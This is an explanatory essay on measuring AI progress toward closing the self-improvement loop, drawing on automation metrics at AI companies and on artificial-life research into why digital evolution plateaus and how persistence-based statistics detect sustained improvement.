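# Measuring how close AI systems are to closing the self-improvement loop

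## The self-improvement loop and what closing it would mean

The self-improvement loop is the cycle in which an AI system helps build its successor, which then helps build the next one. This work is called AI research and development (AI R&D), and it includes data, architecture, training and evaluation. People did nearly all of it until recently, but by late 2026 the leading AI companies were handing a good part of it to their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, an outside evaluator, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's pace of progress was roughly double its earlier rate.

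The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

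Good's argument makes it plausible that a better designer produces a better design. It doesn't establish how much better each design is than the last, how long each step takes, or whether the steps shrink. Good also starts from a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, whereas current models are far ahead of people at some parts of research and behind them at others.

The idea is now called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. Today, a company's whole development process improves, including its staff, chips and current models, rather than a single program rewriting itself. Each cycle of this process produces a new model.

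### Once round the loop

Each turn of the loop has five stages: choosing data, choosing an architecture, training the model, evaluating it, and using the finished model to do research. In practice the stages overlap, and developers try many small versions before they commit to a large one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes in general terms what the company's staff still do: they set the research goals, pick out the ideas and results worth following up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

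Developers first gather, filter and generate the data a model learns from, which includes text, code, images and records of AI systems attempting tasks. AI already does some of this work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) list dataset creation among the research tasks that AI can perform. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that current models are already producing better training data for the next generation. People still decide what the new model should be good at, which largely determines what data it needs.

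An architecture is the plan of a neural network: which computations it performs and how they connect. All current frontier models use one called the Transformer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, points out that ideas as big as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help) are well suited to that work. They are much weaker at inventing methods, and new ideas still come mostly from people. Owen and Bye asked agents to discover a technique that would match the gains from a recent paper the models had never seen. In that paper, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of the paper's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

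Training is the expensive run in which the network adjusts its internal numbers to fit the data. Much of the work around it is engineering, which is where AI has advanced furthest. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into Anthropic's codebase. AI agents also diagnose failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. People direct and review such work, and they decide which runs get computing power. According to the website Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI still cannot, on its own, contribute anything of great significance to the most important parts of model training, though researchers speak of "signs of life".

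Developers use evaluation to find out whether the new model is better than the old one and whether it is safe to use. Models now check a lot of other models' output. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged, and a Claude judge scores whether coding sessions succeeded. People choose the problems, write the scoring rules for open-ended projects and decide which results to trust. They also still review code, which has become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than people can read it.

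Finally, the company gives the new model to its own researchers. In mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still decide what to work on next and whether to deploy the model.

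A fully closed loop would need none of this human work. Anthropic describes the end point as a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says AI has not reached it.

### Four questions about the loop

"AI writes most of our code", "AI is building itself", and the prediction of Good's intelligence explosion are different claims that are easy to confuse. A measurement that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

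The automation share is the fraction of AI R&D work that AI does at a stated level of human involvement. The level of involvement matters because a company could count a task as AI work whether the agent finished it alone or needed three corrections, even though the agent contributed less in the second case.

Closure is the degree to which AI-made improvements pass through every stage of development and end up in the next system. A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows why this needs its own measurement. The company gave Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents,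 which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where an improvement has to work if a successor is to benefit.

Acceleration is a rise in the rate of capability progress over an earlier baseline, whatever its cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the research group's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI-written code is an unlikely cause, because Claude's share of the code at Anthropic was still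 in the low single digits ten months later.

Self-amplification means that each gain in research ability causes a larger gain in the next cycle, so the reproduction number (the size of the next gain relative to the one that caused it) is above one. Good's argument depends on this claim. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of how AI might accelerate AI R&D and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

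A hypothetical example shows that these questions can have different answers. A laboratory does research at a steady speed of 1. It then brings in a model that does 90% of the research, and every improvement the model finds goes into its successor. Research speed rises to 2. The successor is better still, but the easy improvements are gone, so it adds only 0.5. The next model adds 0.25, bringing the speed to 2.75. If each gain continues to be half the one before, the speed will never reach 3. This laboratory has a high automation share, complete closure and a large acceleration, but no self-amplification, because each gain leads to another only half its size.

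If each gain in a second laboratory instead causes another 1.2 times its size, the additions are 1, 1.2 and 1.44. Research speed passes 3 with the first successor and keeps rising until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. The first jump, from 1 to 2, is the same in both laboratories, so someone who saw only that jump could not tell them apart.

Genewein and colleagues describe what strong feedback could look like over a longer period. In exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, so a quantity that doubles in a year takes another year to double again. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity. The first doubling might take a year, the next six months and the one after that three months. If that pattern continued, the quantity would become infinite after two years. Ray Solomonoff first discussed this possibility for self-improving AI in 1985.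 Real systems run into friction long before that point, and their growth levels off into an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where the friction sets in for automated AI research, and they recommend tracking it quantitatively.

### Three possible futures

*When AI builds itself* sets out three ways the loop might develop. In one, the trend stalls and today's capabilities spread through the economy. This could happen because more data and computing power might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips or electricity might run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve without slowing. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the early part of an S-curve doesn't show slowing either.

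In another possible future, efficiency gains compound while people continue to set directions and judge results. Anthropic believes the evidence points to this future. It identifies the main limit on these gains as Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a project instantly, while people do the remaining 20%, one step after another, at their old speed. The project then takes a fifth of the time it used to, and it can't get any faster until AI takes over some of the remaining work.

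The last is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and the pace of progress depends on how much computing power is available. People would shift mostly to overseeing and verifying the work. This is where Anthropic is least certain whether the systems would stay under control, because small faults in one model could compound as it builds the next.

Much of the difference between these futures depends on what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. To get early evidence on models' taste, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had then taken an unhelpful detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It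 preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. On 127 other moments where the human's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models' judgment is improving but is still well behind that of good researchers at their best.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people see AI self-improvement. Salvaggio discusses the talk of an intelligence explosion alongside the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, for which it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This interest is a reason to want measurements that don't depend on a company's interpretation of its own data.

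### Artificial life as a precedent

The field of artificial life has also been working on a similar problem since the 1980s. It tries to find the general principles of life by building systems that behave like living things. The computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the name, and the field took shape at a 1987 workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* recounts. Some of its researchers build robots and some work with chemicals or cells, but the branch most relevant here works in software.

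In digital evolution, computer programs copy themselves with errors and compete for their host machine's memory and processing time. Most errors are harmful, but occasionally one produces a program that copies itself more successfully, and its descendants spread. No one designs these improvements. The process depends on the errors. A simulated chemical system by Stuart Bartlett and David Louapre could learn and replicate, but its copies never differed from their parents, so it had no way to become more complex.

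The best-known early example is Tierra, a virtual world by the ecologist Thomas Ray in which programs replicate, mutate and compete. Researchers hoped that such worlds would show open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new adaptive features. Only the Earth's biosphere is known to have done this. In Tierra and similar systems, complexity and novelty eventually reach a lasting plateau, even though the process keeps running.

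The last part of that definition makes the field a useful precedent. After the plateau, the programs keep copying, mutating and displacing one another, and a person watching the screen would still see plenty of change. Artificial life researchers therefore had to ask, decades before AI companies did, how to tell lasting improvement from a temporary run of improvement followed by activity without progress. A laboratory whose agents run more experiments every month faces the same question. Artificial life researchers have not settled it. *Scientific American* says the field lacks shared standards for judging its own work, and Stuart Kauffman, one of its founders, now believes it cannot achieve open-ended evolution.

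The comparison has limits. Evolution in Tierra has no goal, whereas a laboratory has goals for its next model and can measure how far it is from them. Evolution also cannot plan, because a mutation survives only if it helps now. Engineers can spend a year on an approach that only helps later, and they can change their method when progress slows. AI developers also keep adding computing power, while a digital world is limited to the computer it runs on. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these come to roughly a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power.

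All of this gives AI development ways past a plateau that digital evolution lacks, so we can't predict from Tierra's plateau that Claude's development will stall too. The same advantages make the loop harder to measure, because when a laboratory's models improve, the cause may be the loop, a larger budget, or a good idea from a member of staff. A digital evolution researcher can rerun the same world on the same computer with selection switched off and compare the results, but an AI company has only one history to study, in which money, hardware, people and models all change at once.

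## Why digital evolution systems plateau

Researchers have changed one rule of a digital world at a time to see whether improvement lasts longer, and have found several explanations for why it stops. The explanations matter for AI R&D because they call for different remedies. More computing power, for example, helps a system that needs more time but not one that has run out of tasks to master.

### Tierra

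*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single copy of a program he had written, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Each program had its own simulated processor, and the programs took turns running. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Mutations came from copying mistakes and random changes to the memory.

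To copy itself, the ancestor first calculated its length from the positions of the markers at its beginning and end. Another marker, in the middle, showed where its copying routine began. A single-bit mutation could make this middle marker match the end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run, though not overwrite, each other's code, so they could use a neighbour's copying routine. Ray called them parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

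Programs with 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Later, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, followed by 27-instruction cheaters that exploited them. Ray had designed none of these strategies, and he described the result as open-ended evolution.

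Standish reached a different conclusion in a later paper, *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, which measured the complexity of Tierran programs. Complexity here is roughly the number of instructions that must stay unchanged for a program to keep behaving the same way towards others. In a run of 6 billion instructions, program length grew from 80 to 526, but complexity did not grow. Standish sorted the programs into 26 types by behaviour, and none scored higher than the ancestor, which scored about 70. A 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through the run scored about 34, so most of its length was junk. Standish acknowledged that the run was not especially long and that complexity might take longer to build up.

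According to Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, the first parasite in Tierra lived alongside its hosts and added to the variety of the world, but most later innovations drove older programs extinct without opening up any unused resource. Tierra therefore kept producing new programs while the range of ways to live in it stayed about the same.

### Avida and the EQU function

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, gives each program private memory and rewards useful calculations with extra processing time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but not do any logic. Performing one of nine logic functions multiplied a program's energy supply, by 2 for the easiest functions and by 32 for the hardest,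 EQU.

EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match. The programs' language has only one logic operation, NAND, and a program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU, coordinated with other instructions that move the data.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The EQU-only populations produced more genomes on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million, but they failed because selection didn't favor programs that had the parts from which EQU could be built. In one population the researchers examined closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

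No particular simple function was essential for evolving EQU. Each of 36 further environments left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and ten populations ran in each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% when every function was rewarded.

The route to EQU also included harmful mutations. In the closely examined population, the mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. A process that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected this mutation. An AI laboratory that keeps only changes that immediately raise a score likewise risks discarding changes that later improvements depend on.

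Avida also shows the simplest cause of a plateau, which is a finite list of rewarded tasks. The rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets the maximum, 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) times the basic energy supply. The closely examined lineage reached this maximum after about 306 of its 344 genetic changes, and after that it could improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

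This cause is easy to recognise in the data because the score climbs in jumps and stops at a maximum that the experimenter could have calculated beforehand. An AI benchmark has the same problem when models approach 100%, because it can no longer show whether they are improving. Adding tasks raises the maximum. Standish reports that complexity rose in Avida when researchers gave its programs a sequence of arithmetic tasks. But the longer list also has a maximum, so somebody has to keep adding tasks.

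### Worlds that organisms cannot enrich

In nature, organisms supply each other with new tasks. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, give the example of giraffes, which could not have evolved before there were trees. If organisms can't change their world in this way, variety grows only until the original niches are full.

Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that any open-ended system must meet:

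- An organism can reproduce only if it passes a test that is hard enough to rule out trivial behaviour. The organism that starts the run has to pass it too.
- New organisms create new ways of passing the test.
- Organisms decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- Nothing in the system limits how large or complex an organism can become, apart from practical limits such as memory.

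They think all four are necessary but leave open whether the four are enough. The list doesn't include competition or a fitness score that ranks organisms against each other. They leave out the score because it can eliminate an organism whose descendants would have evolved something new.

Chromaria is a world built to test the idea. Each creature has an evolved body of coloured pixels and a neural network that steers it. The creature starts at the centre of a flat world with coloured borders and has one chance to settle on a spot whose colours match its own. If it succeeds, it joins the queue to reproduce and its body stays where it is. Later creatures can settle on that body if they match it, so a creature with a new colour gives others a new place to settle.

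The experiment tested only the condition that new organisms create new opportunities. Soros and Stanley ran five normal and five control runs in each of two worlds, each lasting 50,000 reproductions. In the control runs, creatures could not sense each other, so they could settle only on the borders and the white background. The population spread well beyond its starting area and diversified in every normal run but in none of the control runs. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal runs, with an average variance of 1,273 compared with 380 in one world and 1,579 compared with 625 in the other.

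This is good evidence that interaction mattered in Chromaria, but much weaker evidence of open-ended evolution, because a population can diversify for 50,000 reproductions and then stop. The normal runs in one of the worlds also kept ending in similar ring-shaped patterns, which suggests that evolution there was biased toward certain outcomes.

### Encodings that cannot express new kinds of thing

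Organisms can also keep changing forever without producing anything fundamentally new. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) uses simulated animals to illustrate three kinds of innovation. An exploratory innovation rearranges or adjusts what is already there, such as by lengthening a creature's limbs. An expansive innovation is a new example of a familiar idea, such as walking on legs in a world where creatures had only slithered. A transformational innovation introduces a new idea, such as flight in a world where creatures had only moved along the ground.

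Taylor then looks at what could sustain each kind of innovation. Arms races, changes that organisms make to their surroundings, and evolvable mutation mechanisms can all stop a population from settling at one fitness peak. But he concludes that these standard ingredients of evolution sustain only exploratory innovation, which moves a population around a space of possible organisms without making the space bigger.

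The other two kinds depend on the material that organisms are made of and the laws of their world. They can arise from parts that have several properties at once. Scientific American notes that feathers kept prehistoric birds warm before they were useful for flight. Most simulated parts do only what the programmer specified, so they have no extra properties that evolution could use. Taylor observes that the most impressive transformational innovations in artificial systems have come from physical devices, where all of physics is available.

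Another route is to use parts that do something new in combination. Instructions joined in the right order can make a new algorithm, whereas batteries joined end to end only produce a higher voltage. Tierra and Avida have this advantage, but it isn't enough by itself. Taylor describes Tierra's environment as very impoverished, which leaves its programs few uses for a new algorithm. For software, he suggests richer simulated laws or access to outside resources. An example would be trading programs that could find and use new data sources on the internet.

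The sign of a limited encoding is that a description written at the start of the run still covers everything at the end, with changes to its numbers but no new categories. This test depends on who writes the description, so researchers should write it before they see the results.

### Cheap strategies and short runs

Complexity usually puts a digital organism at some disadvantage. In Tierra, a longer program takes longer to copy, so a shorter one that still works will outbreed it unless the extra code is useful. The University of Delaware's magazine Messenger reported that Tierra's smallest creature had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than its ancestor. Something similar happens in cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to their neighbours. In *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2023), simulations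 tended to pass through a diverse and creative phase before fast-expanding patterns took over.

When a system plateaus because strategies that use few resources win, reproduction gets faster while complexity stalls or falls, and a few simple types fill the world. One remedy is to remove the penalty on size, which Ray could do in Tierra by giving each program processing time in proportion to its length. Standish's run used that setting, and its programs grew longer without growing more complex, because complexity still brought no benefit. The cellular automata study suggests conserving mass and limiting energy, so that rapid expansion is penalized too.

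Soros and Stanley's minimum test for reproduction is another way to counter plateaus, since it rules out organisms that only multiply. The test's difficulty has to be set carefully. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied it in Chromaria and found that it could determine whether evolution stagnated completely.

Finally, a system may have no barrier and just need more organisms or more time. Complex features depend on rare combinations of mutations, which a small population seldom produces and easily loses by chance. If this is the cause, larger and longer runs should get further. A long plateau can end suddenly. In several of Ray's long Tierra runs, programs stayed near their original size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then grew to between 400 and 800 instructions long within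 one or two million more.

Extra trials don't always help, as the EQU-only populations showed. To find what limits a system, a researcher can double the population, double the length of the run and change the rewards in separate experiments. If only the change in rewards helps, population size and run length were not the obstacle.

### Evolution with a language model

The systems described so far mutate programs at random. A language model trained on code can propose changes that are more likely to work. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combined such changes with an arms race in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a memory of 8,000 addresses and compete to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote and modified the warriors. In early tests, larger models did not do significantly better.

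Each run began with one warrior. In the first round, the system evolved a new warrior to beat it, and in each later round it evolved one to beat all the previous champions together. To avoid getting stuck, the system grouped candidates by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best in each group. Removing this step made the results worse, especially in later rounds.

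The arms race did produce better all-round warriors. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, these specialists could beat or tie with 96% of the human-written warriors, but each one managed only 28% on average. In the arms race, the average share rose from round to round, and one warrior reached about 85%.

The runs also partly converged. The researchers compared 96 runs that had started from different warriors. They described each champion's behaviour by its results against 317 human-written warriors, most of which it had never faced. Over successive rounds, the champions of different runs became more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and showed up only when the researchers pooled many runs. Their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number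 of rounds.

Within each run, behaviour also changed more and more slowly. This is partly because the rules add opponents each round, so each new champion changes the task less. The newest champion is one of two opponents in round 2, but one of ten in round 10. The growing number of opponents can't explain why separate runs became more alike. Kumar and colleagues think that many different starting points lead towards the same general-purpose way of fighting.

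Fighting only the latest champion keeps the task changing, which should counter the slowdown, but it led to many more cycles in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Using ten past champions instead of one reduced the number of such cycles by 77%. A system that fights only recent champions can therefore win every round without making overall progress. Comparing its warriors with a fixed set of human warriors can reveal this, but can't measure further improvement once a warrior beats the whole set.

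The system therefore still tended to slow down, even with a capable source of mutations. The experiment used one small model in one game, so it can't show how far a stronger model would get.

### Telling a plateau from a slow climb

All of this depends on recognising a plateau, which is hard when progress is slowing but hasn't stopped. The best-known attempt to solve this uses bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the EQU study, started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor and gave them a fresh supply of the same food every day. The laboratory freezes samples as it goes, so it can thaw the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. Fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's when they compete, so the ancestor serves as a fixed evaluator.

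Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) compares two formulas for fitness *w* after *t* generations to test whether fitness was approaching a ceiling.

Hyperbola: *w* = 1 + *at* / (*t* + *b*)

Power law: *w* = (1 + *ct*)<sup>*d*</sup>

Both curves start at 1, the fitness of the ancestor. In the hyperbola, *t* / (*t* + *b*) approaches 1 as *t* grows, so fitness approaches a ceiling of 1 + *a*, with half of the total gain reached by generation *b*. The power law has no ceiling. Once *t* is large, every doubling of time multiplies fitness by about 2<sup>*d*</sup>, so gains keep coming but each one takes longer than the last.

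In a made-up example, a hyperbola with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 2,400 can look similar to a power law with *c* = 0.005 and *d* = 0.1.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 2,000 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 5,000 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 20,000 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| 50,000 | 1.57 | 1.74 |
| 100,000 | 1.59 | 1.86 |

For the first 10,000 generations, the curves differ by at most about 0.03, which ordinary measurement error could hide. By generation 50,000, the hyperbola has almost reached its ceiling of 1.6, while the power law has passed 1.6 and is still rising.

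A good fit to the early data can't show which formula is right, so Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski tested how well each one predicted later data. They fitted both to only the first 20,000 generations, extended the curves to generation 50,000, and compared them with the bacteria's measured fitness. The power law's predictions were accurate, but the hyperbola's were too low because fitness was still climbing slowly rather than approaching a plateau.

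This doesn't prove that the bacteria will improve forever. A curve with a much higher ceiling could look like a power law for 50,000 generations, and no bacterium can divide infinitely fast. Progress can also be slow without a ceiling. In the example, the power law gains only 7% between generations 50,000 and 100,000.

The same test works for any series of scores, including those of AI models, as long as the measurement stays the same and there is enough later data to predict. But the bacteria's food and flasks have hardly changed since 1988, whereas a growing computing budget can keep AI scores rising even if the research process has plateaued.

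A fitness curve can also fail to show new kinds of ability. On the LTEE website's *Evolution of Novelty* page, Lenski writes that he made the environment as simple as possible, which left little room for anything new to evolve. Yet after more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the start and which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. An observer couldn't have predicted this from the smooth rise in fitness up to then.

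## How artificial life tests for sustained improvement

Many evolving systems, unlike Lenski's bacteria, have no fitness score to plot. Biologists can't revive a trilobite to compete with living animals, for example. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, and Norman Packard began measuring what survives and for how long, which is simpler. They reasoned that a useful innovation should last longer than it would by chance.

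### Counting what persists

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, turned this idea into a test. The researcher first chooses which components to track, such as genes, genotypes (an organism's complete set of genes), species or families of species. Each component *i* has an activity counter, *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. A genotype that arose 500 steps ago and still exists has an activity of 500, however many organisms carry it. Once it dies out, it no longer contributes.

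The researcher then calculates four quantities at each time *t*:

Diversity: *D*(*t*) = the number of components present

Total activity: *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) = the sum of *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) over the components present

Mean cumulative activity: *Ā*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) = *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) / *D*(*t*)

New activity: *A*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) = (the sum of *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) over components with *a*<sub>0</sub> ≤ *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) ≤ *a*<sub>1</sub>) / *D*(*t*)

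The limits *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> define a narrow band of ages. A component in this band has only just lasted long enough to count as useful, so new activity measures how quickly useful innovations appear.

Bedau (1999), in *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution*, explains why the arrival of useful components and their accumulation need separate measures. If a set of useful components survives indefinitely and no new ones appear, total activity keeps rising while new activity falls to zero. If useful components keep appearing but soon disappear, new activity stays positive while total activity stays low.

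Some useless components also last a long time through luck, so the researcher uses a shadow run to estimate how much persistence to expect without selection. The shadow run has the same mutation rate as the real run, and whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen organism reproduces or dies in the shadow run. Because these organisms are chosen at random, a component's usefulness doesn't affect how long it lasts in the shadow run.

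To set the band, the researcher counts how often each age occurs in the two runs. Low ages are more common in the shadow run, and high ages are more common in the real run. Above the age where the two counts cross, persistence is better evidence of usefulness than of luck. The researcher sets *a*<sub>0</sub> slightly below that age and *a*<sub>1</sub> slightly above it.

### A worked example

Suppose a small population starts with two components, K and L, and runs for eight steps. The numbers here are the steps in which each component existed.

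| Run | Components |
|---|---|
| Real | K 1–8, L 1–2, M 3–8, N 4, P 5–8, Q 7–8 |
| Shadow | K 1–3, L 1–4, R 3–5, S 4–6, T 5–7, U 6–8, V 7–8, W 7–8, X 8 |

At step 4, the real run contains K, M and N, aged 4, 2 and 1, and the shadow run contains L, R and S, with the same ages. Both runs therefore have a diversity of 3, a total activity of 7 and a mean activity of 2.33.

By step 8 the real run and the shadow have diverged. The real run contains K, M, P and Q, aged 8, 6, 4 and 2, for a total of 20 and a mean of 5. The shadow's four components are aged 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 8 and a mean of 2. Subtracting the shadow's mean from the real run's leaves 3, which chance doesn't explain.

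Counting every age over all eight steps gives the threshold:

| Age | Times it occurs in the real run | Times it occurs in the shadow |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The counts cross between 3 and 4, so a component counts as "new" in this test when it reaches age 4. In the real run, K does so at step 4, M at step 6 and P at step 8. New activity is therefore 4/3 = 1.33 at steps 4 and 6, and 4/4 = 1 at step 8. In the shadow, only L reaches age 4, at step 4, where it cancels out K. That leaves new activity at steps 6 and 8, so the real run was still producing useful components when it ended, though eight steps can't show whether it would have continued.

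In *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, Rechtsteiner and Bedau also divide the difference in mean activity by the shadow's activity, which here gives an "excess activity" of (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5. They warn that this number has no particular correlation with fitness. It measures how much of the components' survival is due to their usefulness, and a population of long-lived components may still be poorly adapted.

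### Echo, its shadow and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes by their long-term behaviour, after allowing for chance:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | Echo's shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at some moderate mutation rates |
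| 3: unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so in class 3 it grows without limit because diversity does.

John Holland designed Echo to show natural selection creating complex structures. Its agents carry strings of letters that determine which other agents they fight, trade and mate with, and they reproduce once they have gathered enough resources to copy those strings. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the chance that nearby agents interact, and a tax on the agents' resources.

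With almost no mutation, Echo usually had only one genotype at a time. That genotype's age rose by one each step in both Echo and the shadow, so the difference was zero. With mutation near its maximum, nearly every child differed from its parent and no useful genotype could spread. Both extremes fell into class 1. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interactions and a substantial tax, new and mean activity rose well above the shadow's, but diversity stayed bounded, which put Echo in class 2. No setting produced class 3. The shadows all belonged in class 1, since subtracting one random run from a similar one leaves no excess activity.

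Bedau and colleagues used two fossil data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. They put life on Earth in class 3 because diversity grew over the long term despite mass extinctions, new activity stayed positive, and mean activity was bounded.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fossil record, the only example of class 3, was also the only one without a shadow to serve as a proper control. Bedau and colleagues argued that it doesn't need one, since badly adapted families would mostly have vanished without leaving fossils. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which can make diversity appear to rise.

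### Passing the test

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system belonged in class 3, and they ranked building one among the field's highest priorities. A year later, Maley tried to build one as simply as possible, with four "Urmodels" on a grid of 256 by 256 squares. Each occupied square held a species, represented by a string of 32 bits. Species spread to neighbouring squares, and Maley stopped the runs before the grid filled up.

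In Urmodel 1, species copied themselves into empty squares with one bit changed. Diversity climbed steadily, but there was no selection, so the run's activity was identical to its shadow's. In Urmodel 2, selection favoured species that differed from their neighbours, and new activity dwindled. In Urmodel 3, the species were parasites, and each square contained a host with a fixed pattern of 32 bits. A parasite could displace a neighbour if it matched the host at least as well as the neighbour did. Diversity, mean activity and new activity all kept rising. In Urmodel 4, the hosts could evolve as well, and the run again had rising diversity and positive new activity.

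Maley counted Urmodels 3 and 4 as unbounded but wrote that "no one would be satisfied with Urmodel 3" as an open-ended system. Its niches were laid out in advance, and it could never produce anything surprising.

Urmodel 4 also exposed a weakness in counting persistence. When hosts and parasites adapt to each other, a successful mutation spreads, the other side evolves a response, and the mutation dies out while its counter is still low. Maley suggested also counting components that spread unusually fast. The same problem could arise in AI research, where a better training method may replace a good one within months.

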